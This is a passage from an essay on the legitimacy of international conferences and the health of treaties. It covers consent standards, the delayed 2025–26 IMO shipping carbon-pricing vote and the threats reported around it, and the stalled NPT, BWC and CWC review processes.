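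Buchanan and Keohane answer that weak states are a majority inside most international institutions and have more to fear from what strong states do outside them. That seems right for bodies with one vote per country, but it is less reassuring for the UN Security Council or an invitation-only summit. The case against universal consent therefore depends on the rule that would replace it, and Guzman's 190 states would need some protection in case they are among the three outvoted next time.

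### A combined standard

Buchanan and Keohane also reject a world democracy as the test, because there is no global electorate with shared media, parties and courts. They propose a standard with three parts:

- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should continue to consent to the institution, though a few may refuse.
- The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must also provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and broadly do what it claims to do.
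- It must supply the information that outsiders need to check all this, and let them challenge its goals and its choice of whom to answer to.

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of the second part's requirements it meets and the better it meets them. The requirement that an institution do what it says it does is easy to overlook. In the 1990s, for example, the IMF relaxed its own lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons, according to research by Randall Stone that the essay cites.

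Outsiders can see whether an institution answers questions, even though they often can't tell whether it works well. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to buying a used car. If the seller won't let a mechanic look at it, the buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong. They concede that openness can make agreement harder, because negotiators tend to posture when they bargain in public.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard is difficult to apply to a single conference. It sets no minimum number of democracies that must consent, and a new body has no record to judge. It also gives little weight to the consent of China's government, without which a treaty on advanced AI would be close to useless. Even if they are right that such consent cannot confer moral authority, a conference may need to seek it, because a government told that its consent doesn't count has little reason to regard the outcome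 as legitimate.

### Reasons and results

Some writers think legitimacy depends mainly on the quality of the discussion. Brunnée, for example, holds that treaty rules gain force when states take part in making them and give one another reasons. A government that loses after a fair hearing knows that the others considered its argument, and it can hope to win next time with a better one.

Discussion and voting can also help a group find the right answer. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Coercing a fairly small share of the voters can make the result much less reliable. If threats make 20 of the 101 vote for the wrong option, the right answer needs 51 votes from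 the remaining 81, and the chance of getting them is only about a third.

The calculation applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a mirror bacterium could survive in soil. Conferences often decide who should bear a burden, and on those questions a majority may simply vote in its own interest. The calculation also assumes that voters judge independently, and governments that rely on the same scientific reports do not.

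An alternative is to judge institutions by their results. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international law can have some legitimacy on these grounds even if it is neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. States have a reason to follow a body's rules if doing so protects people better than relying on their own judgement. This seems right for an ozone treaty with decades of measurements behind it. It is less useful for a technology that could cause a single irreversible disaster, because people must decide whether to trust the body before they can see its results. They have to judge it mainly by its procedures, which they can examine beforehand.

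### Conditions that an observer can check

These accounts disagree about what finally makes a decision legitimate, but they suggest five conditions for a conference to meet.

| Condition | What to check | A case that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Affected states are present and able to take part | Whether they had the papers, staff and time to understand the proposal | Asilomar in 1975, where most participants were molecular biologists |
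| Reasons and evidence are public | Whether outsiders can test the claims behind the decision | The unrecorded sessions on autonomous weapons |
| Objections get an answer | Whether supporters responded before adoption | Climate COPs where the chair ignored a state asking to speak |
| Agreement is free of threats | Whether states voted to avoid an unrelated punishment | The 2025 vote on shipping emissions |
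| The decision can be revised | Whether there is a procedure for reconsidering it | The geoengineering moratorium, which has no agreed way to end |

Delegates can bargain in private if they then publish their reasons for the text and leave time for replies. The ability to revise a decision matters most when a body can make law without new consent from states, because a state may need a way to undo a rule it never ratified.

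The absence of threats is the hardest condition to define, since all diplomacy involves pressure. A state that says it won't join a treaty is only describing its own choice. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions penalise states outside the treaty, but they are written into it, apply equally to all those states and concern the same chemicals the treaty controls. Threatening a delegate's visa has none of these features. A reasonable test is whether a government would write the penalty into the treaty and accept that it applies to everyone, including itself.

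### The shipping vote of October 2025

In October 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, was due to adopt the Net-Zero Framework, a worldwide charge on ships' carbon emissions. Shipping produces about 3% of global greenhouse gas emissions. Ships that missed their targets for cleaner fuel would have had to buy "remedial units". According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the money would have gone into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

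The framework was an amendment to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. Adopting it required a two-thirds majority (SWZ Maritime, *IMO postpones decision on shipping's net-zero framework*, 2025). Only parties to the relevant annex could vote on adoption, according to ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session* (2025). Countries had approved the draft in April by 63 votes to 16 (Schuler, *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*, 2025).

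The session opened in London on 14 October and spent most of the week on procedure. The IMO normally uses an opt-out rule, but Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* (2025) reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia wanted "explicit" acceptance, which would have made it harder to bring the framework into force. On 17 October, before any vote on the framework, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, a motion that needs only a simple majority.

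The motion to delay the International Maritime Organization's vote on its Net-Zero Framework by one year passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight states absent, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. Russia, China and the big oil exporters voted for the delay, most EU countries voted against it, and Greece and Cyprus abstained. The motion would have failed if four of its 57 supporters had voted against it.

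Opponents could probably have blocked the framework itself with fewer votes. If the same 106 states had voted on adoption, 36 votes against would have been enough. Some governments may have been willing to postpone the framework but not to be seen rejecting it.

Each side explained the vote differently. Saudi Arabia asked the meeting to "take a pause and choose unity", and Singapore also wanted more time. Brazil replied that a delay amounted to rejection, because every date in the framework would need to change. Pacific island delegates walked out in protest.

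In August, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and three cabinet colleagues had called the framework "a global carbon tax on Americans levied by an unaccountable UN organization" in their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. They argued it would raise prices, favour China and exclude fuels in which American companies led. They warned other members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if the framework passed.

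SWZ Maritime reports that in August the American government warned other governments of higher tariffs, visa restrictions and extra port charges. A second American statement, on 10 October, added possible sanctions on officials who sponsored such policies. Part of the evidence that governments were pressured therefore comes from the American government's own statements.

Reports of pressure on individual delegates rest on weaker evidence. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) cites eight anonymous European envoys, officials and observers, who said that national delegates had reported personal threats. One official described people "being summoned to the U.S. Embassy in London" and threats that relatives would lose their visas. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, told the news agency AFP that he had never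 experienced such a meeting in 28 years (*UN regulator says shipping still wants to decarbonize*, 2025).

It is harder to establish whether the threats changed the result. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some states that had supported the framework in April voted for the delay. But researchers at University College London, in a readout that India Shipping News published, concluded that American and Saudi pressure was central but not the full explanation. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* reports that developing countries had their own worries about freight costs and food security, and that senior American officials had pressed several Pacific governments to withdraw their support. Four switched votes would have defeated the motion, so the threats could easily have been decisive, but nobody can show that they were.

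The adjournment followed the IMO's rules but did badly on most of the five conditions. Nearly all the states taking part were in the room, but Lloyd's List describes delegates on the last morning as unsure what they were voting on and in what order. The stated reason, unity, was public but had nothing to do with the framework's merits. Brazil's objection about the dates went unanswered. The decision was formally easy to revise, though each year of delay makes the IMO's target of net-zero emissions by about 2050 harder to reach. The threats are the most serious failing because they make it impossible to treat the 57 votes as the judgements of 57 governments.

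The opponents also had an argument about legitimacy, since a rule that raises costs for Americans over their elected government's objection overrides a democracy. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, that is a reason for caution, but a single democracy has no veto, particularly where emissions harm people in other countries. A two-thirds vote would have had a good claim to acceptance if it had been free of threats and had followed a proper answer to the concerns about food prices.

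### What happened to the framework in 2026

The year's delay did not bring the two sides much closer.

| Date | What the IMO considered | For the framework | For delaying or changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | A vote on approving the draft | 63 | 16 against |
| October 2025 | A vote on adjourning for a year | 49 | 57 |
| April–May 2026 | Positions stated in debate, with no vote | 55 | 51 |
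| December 2026 | An outline for a new text, with no vote on the framework | – | – |

The count for spring 2026 comes from *Progress with Net Zero Framework*, published by the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA). Before that session, the US State Department drafted a cable urging members to "end consideration" of the framework, according to E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026) records that nearly 100 delegations spoke and that Dominguez told them they were "back on track" but had to "rebuild trust".

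The postponed vote was due on 4 December 2026, but on the first morning of that week's meeting the IMO announced that its regular committee would use the day instead, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). Dominguez explained afterwards that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and certification, as Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*.

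Delegates left with a three-page outline that would replace two levels of emission targets with one, at least at first. Companies could meet their obligations by investing in clean shipping projects that might earn them a profit, and ships would not have to comply before 2030. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) says talks will resume in April 2027 and a vote could follow that October. It also cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the measures.

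The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the delay and says most countries backed the framework's core design. Tonga feared that the outline only postponed the main fights. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said island states were willing to "bring the fight elsewhere", for example to the International Court of Justice.

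Dominguez had a fair point, since a rule needs the cooperation of the countries where ships are registered and refuel. But if the weaker text passes by consensus in 2027, the lack of objections will be poor evidence that small countries accepted it freely, because states will have reached the compromise under a threat of sanctions.

### Does the public care about procedure?

Researchers study perceived legitimacy with survey experiments. They randomly assign people to read different descriptions of an institution or a decision, then compare how much confidence each group expresses. Because the assignment is random, differences in confidence between the groups should come from the descriptions.

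Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg ran such an experiment in four countries in different parts of the world for *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019). They varied what people read about economic, security and climate organisations, and found that in all three fields both procedure and performance affected people's confidence in the organisations. People responded to democratic qualities such as participation, as well as to expertise and fairness. A conference therefore can't count on good results to make up for a bad procedure, or the reverse.

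People's acceptance of a decision may depend more on whether they like it than on how it was made. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, combined a large number of hypothetical and field experiments. Fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but getting the outcome they wanted was by far the strongest influence. These experiments concerned decisions closer to people's daily lives than a treaty. If the finding also applies to international conferences, even an open and careful one will leave some losers angry, and its organisers should plan to compensate them.

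In 2022 Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera published a survey experiment conducted in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Respondents chose between possible designs for the United Nations. They widely supported keeping or increasing the UN's authority over states, and giving more control to bodies that represent citizens directly. Their support for particular reforms depended partly on whether their own country would gain or lose influence.

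Survey respondents face no consequences for their choices and have often given little thought to international bodies before. The experiments also measure citizens' opinions, whereas governments decide whether to comply. The results are best read as evidence of how much freedom public opinion at home gives a government. A government will find it easier to accept losing a vote if its citizens think the conference was fair, but the effect is probably modest when the loss is large.

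### People without a seat

Governments make a conference's decisions, and many of them do not speak for the people they rule. Leaving out undemocratic states would give their citizens no representative at all. Those citizens cannot rely on democracies either, because democratic leaders answer to their own voters. Buchanan and Keohane hope that independent organisations can help by gathering information, publishing it and challenging official claims. That works only if the conference lets such groups in, and Russia has spent years trying to limit what observers may do in the talks on autonomous weapons. The groups also choose their own causes, and most of the best-funded groups have their headquarters in rich countries.

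A citizens' assembly avoids some of these problems because its members are ordinary people chosen by lottery. The 2021 Global Assembly brought together 100 people from 49 countries to discuss the climate crisis. Organisers first picked places by a lottery weighted by population. Local groups recruited several candidates in each place, and a second lottery chose the members. They met online for 68 hours between October and December, with interpreters and expert briefings, and presented a declaration during the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

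The assembly resembled the world's population far more closely than a room of diplomats does. But with only 100 people, it had a margin of error of about ten percentage points on an evenly divided question. The organisers chose the question and the experts, and no government had promised to respond. A conference could give such an assembly more influence by asking it a specific question early and requiring delegates to publish a reply. For example, it could ask what evidence of safety people would want before anyone built a mirror organism.

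Future people cannot take part in any lottery, although a mistake with these technologies could affect them most. Wales has a commissioner who reviews public bodies' decisions on behalf of future people, and in 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on future generations. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, researchers asked some residents to discuss local policy as if they lived in 2060. These arrangements make future people harder to overlook, but those who speak for them still have to guess what they will want. They can guess most confidently about basic interests, such as being alive and being able to reverse earlier generations' choices.

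### Whose idea of existential risk?

Experts who warn conferences about existential risk may be unrepresentative themselves. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of such risks. They trace it largely to Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers behind the unilateralist's curse. In their account it combines three beliefs:

- People should explore ways of living beyond present human biology.
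- The best future is the one with the greatest total well-being, counting everyone who might ever exist.
- Effects on the far future should often outweigh effects on people alive today.

Few people hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Research on existential risk is concentrated around Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco, and much of its money comes from very rich donors.

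These values can affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definitions, humanity fails if it never reaches the highest feasible level of technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would then count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. They also worry that fear of extinction could justify dangerous responses. They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of what makes the future valuable, and to let a much wider range of people judge which risks are worth taking.

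As these critics acknowledge, an unusual belief can still be true. The case against most of these technologies also doesn't depend on techno-utopian values, since almost every moral tradition condemns killing most of humanity. Their criticism is stronger against the phrase "permanently ruin humanity's prospects", which requires some view of what good prospects are. It also matters for trade-offs, because people who expect great benefits from advanced AI may accept a risk of disaster that others would refuse, and technical expertise gives nobody the right to make that choice for others. A conference can rely on specialists to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but it needs a much broader group to decide what chance is tolerable.

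### When there is no time for everyone

Some people argue that an urgent danger justifies leaving the decision to a smaller or faster body. Buchanan and Keohane accept a limited version of this. An institution that fails one or two of their requirements may still be legitimate if no alternative is feasible, doing without it would be bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct its faults.

Suppose that a technology without rules has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and that a full conference would take 24 months longer than a small group. The extra wait carries a risk of

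1 − 0.999^24

or about 2.4%. If choosing the small group adds less than that to the chance of a catastrophe, through bad rules or because excluded states ignore them, the small group is safer. If the monthly danger is only 0.01%, the wait adds about 0.24%, and the case for hurrying is much weaker. The answer depends heavily on the monthly figure, which is usually a guess, and those who would gain power from an emergency have a reason to guess high.

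In April 2004 the fifteen members of the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to make it illegal for terrorists and other private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council acted about seven months after President Bush called for such a resolution, far faster than most treaties are negotiated. Dozens of other governments spoke at an open debate before the vote, and India objected to the Council's growing habit of legislating for the world. The five permanent members had a veto over the text and kept their own arsenals. Nearly all states have since reported on what they have done to comply, though many have been slow to pass the necessary laws.

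A small body saves time when the delay comes from the number of speakers or the wait for ratifications, but it helps little when the states whose help is essential are in conflict. The shipping talks stalled mainly because the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed a carbon price. A group of ten countries that included both would have had the same dispute, and leaving them out would have made the decision faster but less effective.

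The argument from urgency best supports temporary limits that lapse unless a full conference hears the excluded states and then confirms the limits. It gives much less support to a permanent rule, or to letting a few states go ahead with a dangerous technology, because the excluded states might never get a chance to reverse either decision.

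## Treaty health and the capacity to decide

Temporary limits that a full conference must confirm are of little use if the conference can no longer agree on anything. Its ability to agree depends partly on the condition of the treaty behind it, which diplomats often call the treaty's health. The term has no settled definition. For example, Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, urges the nuclear powers to put "the health of the NPT first and foremost" but never defines it. A workable definition is how well a treaty functions in practice, judged by its membership and withdrawals, compliance disputes, reports, money, staff and ability to reach decisions.

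The table compares the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

| Indicator | NPT | BWC | CWC | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 190 or 191 | Almost 190 | 193 | 198 |
| Withdrawals | North Korea, 2003 | None | None | None |
| Main compliance disputes | Iran's nuclear programme, the nuclear powers' duty to disarm | Russian accusations about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine | Syria's past attacks, alleged Russian use in Ukraine | Illegal production of a banned coolant in China, mostly over by 2019 |
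| Reports | Inspectors check civilian material, but the nuclear powers report on disarmament as they choose | Yearly forms from somewhat more than half the parties | Yearly declarations, which inspectors check | Yearly data from nearly all parties |
| Money | Parties share the cost of each conference | Roughly $2 million a year | About €80 million a year | $965 million for projects in developing countries, 2024–26 |
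| Staff | None of its own | Four | About 500 | About 20, plus the staff of its fund |
| Last agreed review or decision | Review of 2010 | Review of 2022 | Review of 2013, decisions every year | Decisions every year |

Counts of the NPT's parties differ because the parties have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) gives 191, and *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) gives 190.

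Nearly every country belongs to all four treaties, so membership is a poor guide to their health. The other indicators distinguish them much better. The CWC has a mixed record. Its last two review conferences, in 2018 and 2023, ended without an agreed report, but its parties still pass a budget each year because they can put it to a vote. The Montreal Protocol is in the best condition. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and within about two years emissions had fallen back.

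### How a treaty's condition affects its meetings

An unresolved breach can dominate a meeting, because the accusers want other states to condemn it and the accused state has to defend itself. Under a consensus rule, the accused state can also block the whole text. This happened at both failed CWC reviews, where Russia and Syria would not accept what most other governments wanted to write about chemical attacks. The reviews therefore also lost agreed passages on unrelated subjects.

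Missing reports leave delegates without shared facts. The NPT has no specific mechanism for holding the five nuclear powers to their duty to disarm, so regular national reports are the nearest substitute, according to a proposed conference text on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Canadian Pugwash Group's *Permanence with Accountability* recounts that other parties have tried for 25 years to persuade them to report more, without success. A government accused of enlarging its arsenal can therefore dismiss the figures as an outsider's guess. The BWC has a similar problem. Its Article X requires parties to help one another use biology peacefully, but *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that each party decides for itself what the article requires. When an importer complains that an exporter has refused it a licence, the two have no common standard for judging the refusal.

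Unpaid dues can force treaty members to cancel meetings. In 2017 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to cancel the first planned session of their expert group on autonomous weapons because several governments, notably Brazil, were behind on their payments. A shortage of money also affects who can follow the talks. When BWC negotiators split into parallel groups in August 2026, some small delegations could not keep up because they often had only one person available, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

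Broken promises make it harder to strike the next bargain. Suppose a state would give up something worth *c* in return for a promise worth *b*, and believes there is a probability *p* that the other side will keep it. The deal is worth accepting only if

*pb* > *c*

If *c* is 4 and *b* is 10, *p* must be above 40%. If past disappointments have lowered *p* to 20%, the other side must promise something worth more than 20 to get the same concession, and a promise that large may be even harder to believe.

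The NPT's nuclear powers have given the other parties plenty of reason to lower *p*. In 2010 all parties agreed on a 64-step action plan, which included commitments to a smaller role for nuclear weapons and continued restraint on testing. *Stop the bleeding* (Albalawi, Ajudeonu and colleagues, 2024) reports that all five powers then modernised their arsenals, and that China's grew. It also reports that Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, after earlier planning for 180, and that Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, and revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban.

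### The NPT review of 2015

The 2015 conference failed over the weapons-free zone in the Middle East that the parties had called for in 1995. In 2010 they promised to hold a conference on the zone by 2012, but it never took place, as Arms Control Today's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2017) notes.

In New York in May 2015, Egypt and other Arab states wanted a firm date for the conference. The final draft drew on a last-minute Russian plan, according to United Nations University's *Why 2015 NPT Review Conference Fell Apart*. The draft would have required the UN Secretary-General to convene the conference by 1 March 2016. All states in the region, including Israel, which has never joined the NPT, were to set the agenda by consensus. But the wording suggested that the conference would go ahead even if they could not agree, according to CNS's *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates,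 the NPT Review Conference Fails* (2015).

The United States, Britain and Canada rejected this plan on the last day. The American delegate, Rose Gottemoeller, said her government would have accepted the rest of the document. Britain's delegation called the zone the only stumbling block.

The rest of the document was also unpopular. Speaking for 49 states, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt complained of "a reality gap, a credibility gap, a confidence gap, and a moral gap" over disarmament. Kimball and Reif (2015), in *NPT Conference Fails to Reach Consensus*, thought one or more states might have blocked the text over disarmament even without the Middle East dispute. CNS saw no non-nuclear state that seemed ready to do so. CNS's view fits better with events seven years later, when those states again accepted a draft they disliked.

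### The NPT review of 2022

Russian troops were occupying the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine when the tenth NPT Review Conference met in August 2022, and news of shelling there arrived during the first week. Most delegates expected a disaster, but the conference came very close to agreement (Mukhatzhanova 2022, *10th NPT Review Conference*). Egypt and the United States settled the Middle East text early. The conference's president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, moved the hardest bargaining to a small group that met at Finland's mission. This was efficient, but many smaller delegations could not tell what was happening.

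Russia asked for the deletion of every passage on Ukraine's nuclear plants. The other delegations kept the passages but removed a sentence that called on Russia by name to return the plants. Because Russia was otherwise fairly quiet, many delegations believed on the morning of the last day that they had a deal. That afternoon Russia brought the president a set of amendments, too late for anyone to negotiate them. Russia objected to two paragraphs in a 35-page draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Member State Reactions*. Mukhatzhanova thinks Russia had probably been waiting for someone else to reject the text first, but no one did.

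The draft would also have committed the United States and Russia to pursue talks on a successor to New START before it expired in 2026. The nuclear powers had seemed ready to report twice in each five-year cycle and to discuss their reports in dedicated sessions. Zlauvinen saved one part, a working group on improving the reviews, by getting the parties to adopt it separately. Albalawi and colleagues report that when the group met in Vienna in July 2023, a few countries, including China, Iran and Russia, prevented agreement on even modest steps.

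### The NPT review of 2026

The next conference opened on 27 April 2026 in worse conditions. New START had expired in February with no replacement. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and had begun attacking Iran again in February 2026. According to *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons, had lost track of some of Iran's material. On the first day, the United States objected at length to Iran becoming one of the conference's vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial role.

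The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft unusually early to leave time for bargaining. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. The five nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. A call for urgent negotiations became a call for "constructive dialogue". Passages on North Korea and on safety principles for Zaporizhzhia were cut in the final round, apparently because Russia objected, and the cuts angered Japan, South Korea and several European governments. The majority did win one dispute, keeping a passage in support of the test ban although the United States wanted it deleted.

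*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) recounts that only the paragraph on Iran was still in brackets in the last version. The paragraph expressed "serious concern" about unresolved breaches of inspection agreements and ended by stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the conference president had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities.

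Viet could have put the text to the conference and made one side block it in public. On 22 May he decided not to, and told reporters that nobody had blocked consensus because there was none to block. He wanted to remain neutral, and forcing the issue would probably not have changed either government's mind. But his choice also spared both governments the political damage of refusing in public, which is one of the few penalties a chair can impose under a consensus rule.

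The United States then proposed adopting the section on improving the reviews as a separate decision. China replied that the package could not be split up, and Russia also refused. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also lists Iran as an objector. The parties agreed on little more than the dates of their next meetings, including a review conference in 2031.

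### The Biological Weapons Convention since 2001

The BWC has never had inspectors, and its parties' one serious attempt to add them failed in 2001. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a compromise text of about 200 pages, under which states would declare their most relevant laboratories and admit visitors to them. The United States rejected it in July, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but could expose defence research and company secrets.

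The first part of that argument had some merit, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. But the United States also opposed negotiating further for a better text. On the last day of that year's review conference, it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the parties suspended the conference for a year to keep it from collapsing completely. For the next two decades, they met to exchange views but did not resume negotiating a protocol.

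The lack of inspectors mattered in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The parties held a special meeting but had no team of their own to send. Russia then took its complaint to the UN Security Council, where only China voted with it. Most governments thought the accusation baseless, but nobody could settle the matter with an inspection report.

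That December, the Ninth Review Conference nevertheless agreed to set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's seven topics include compliance and verification, and it is due to report to the next review conference, in 2027. Its draft report would create one mechanism for scientific advice and another for cooperation and assistance. On verification, the draft mainly provides for more discussion in a further working group.

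The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, marks formally agreed text in green and informally agreed text in yellow. In August 2026 he hoped to begin by getting formal agreement on yellow passages. CBW Events reports that delegates objected to the first one, and to others they had accepted in private. "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody", Meyer told them. The United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. It also resisted letting donors that are not parties, such as the European Union, pay into a cooperation fund, though every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions.

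By the end of the week, 93.5% of the text was green or yellow. This figure makes the talks look closer to success than they are, because the remaining disputed text includes some of the hardest questions, such as economic sanctions and which later decisions will need consensus. The green text is also provisional until the parties adopt the whole report. If ten disputes remained and negotiators had an independent 90% chance of settling each one, their chance of settling all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%.

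The group's final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. All the parties meet the following week to set dates for the review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was still optimistic, but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to talk privately about working through another treaty, and the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. It bans the use of biological weapons and could support investigations of alleged attacks, but it does not ban making or storing the weapons.

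### Leaving a treaty

Governments can also leave a treaty they no longer want. In the summer of 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and all five were out by February 2026. Each borders Russia, which never joined and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so.

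Ukraine, a party to the landmine treaty, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a party that gives notice of withdrawal during an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict ends. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, when armies most want mines. Ukraine's decision suggests that a restriction on wartime withdrawal will not restrain a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

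The American exits have been much broader. The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris Agreement in January 2026. In the same month President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention and the scientific panel that advises governments on climate change. Of the 66, 31 are in the UN system.

Losing a member can hurt an international body's finances more than its ability to agree. The United States, the WHO's largest donor, left without paying about $260 million in dues, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21%. But its members still adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, four months after American negotiators stopped taking part. The remaining members of a treaty may find it easier to reach consensus, as the parties to the nuclear weapons ban did, but their agreement then covers less of the problem.

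None of this has spread to the NPT so far. Wan notes that no state has left the treaty since North Korea, and sees a greater risk that it "simply fades into irrelevance".

### How many treaties and organisations work

Research on other treaties and organisations suggests that such fading is common. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classified international economic organisations by whether they were still doing their job. About 52% were alive, 10% were dead, and 38% were "zombies", which still operated but made little progress towards their goals. Organisations that could attract good staff and give them some freedom were more likely to stay alive. The percentages don't carry over to arms treaties, but the finding about staff is worrying for the biological weapons treaty, which has four employees.

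In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties. Trade and finance treaties usually did what governments intended, but treaties on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed to improve the results.

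This is a reason not to judge a treaty by its signatures, but it doesn't show that the NPT or the BWC has failed. Researchers usually estimate a treaty's effect by comparing countries that joined with similar ones that didn't, or the same countries before and after joining. The first comparison is nearly impossible when almost every country has joined, and the few that stayed outside the NPT are a poor match because they include those that most wanted the bomb. An average over many treaties also hides successes such as the Montreal Protocol, whose restrictions on trade with non-members are consistent with the finding about enforcement.

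History gives some reason to think the NPT has worked. According to NTI's *Three Strikes*, people in the 1960s feared that dozens of countries would soon have nuclear weapons, and today only nine do. But American and Soviet security guarantees, the cost of a bomb and lack of interest in having one must also have limited the spread.

### Is a failed conference a cause or a symptom?

Rivalry between powerful states could explain both poor treaty health and failed conferences, although the account so far suggests that the first causes the second. Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States bombed Iran for reasons unrelated to review conferences, and delegates then could not agree on paragraphs prompted by those wars. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, argued in 2022 that the NPT's problems went much deeper than the dispute over Ukraine. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after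 New York* (2026) argues that events outside the UN influence the treaty far more than anything delegates do there.

The NPT's history fits this view fairly well. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also failed, according to Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference*, but each time the parties reached important agreements at the next one. Most of the treaty's daily work has also continued through three failed conferences in a row. The IAEA inspects under separate agreements with each country, which need no renewal at a review conference. Inspectors lost track of material in Iran after military attacks, which an agreed document in New York would not have prevented.

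Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, however, because the same rivals behave differently in different treaties. Russia and the United States are as hostile at CWC meetings in The Hague as at NPT meetings in New York. The CWC's reviews have failed too, but its organisation can still vote on a budget and send inspectors. Its voting rule, money and staff have limited the damage, and the NPT's review process has no comparable protection.

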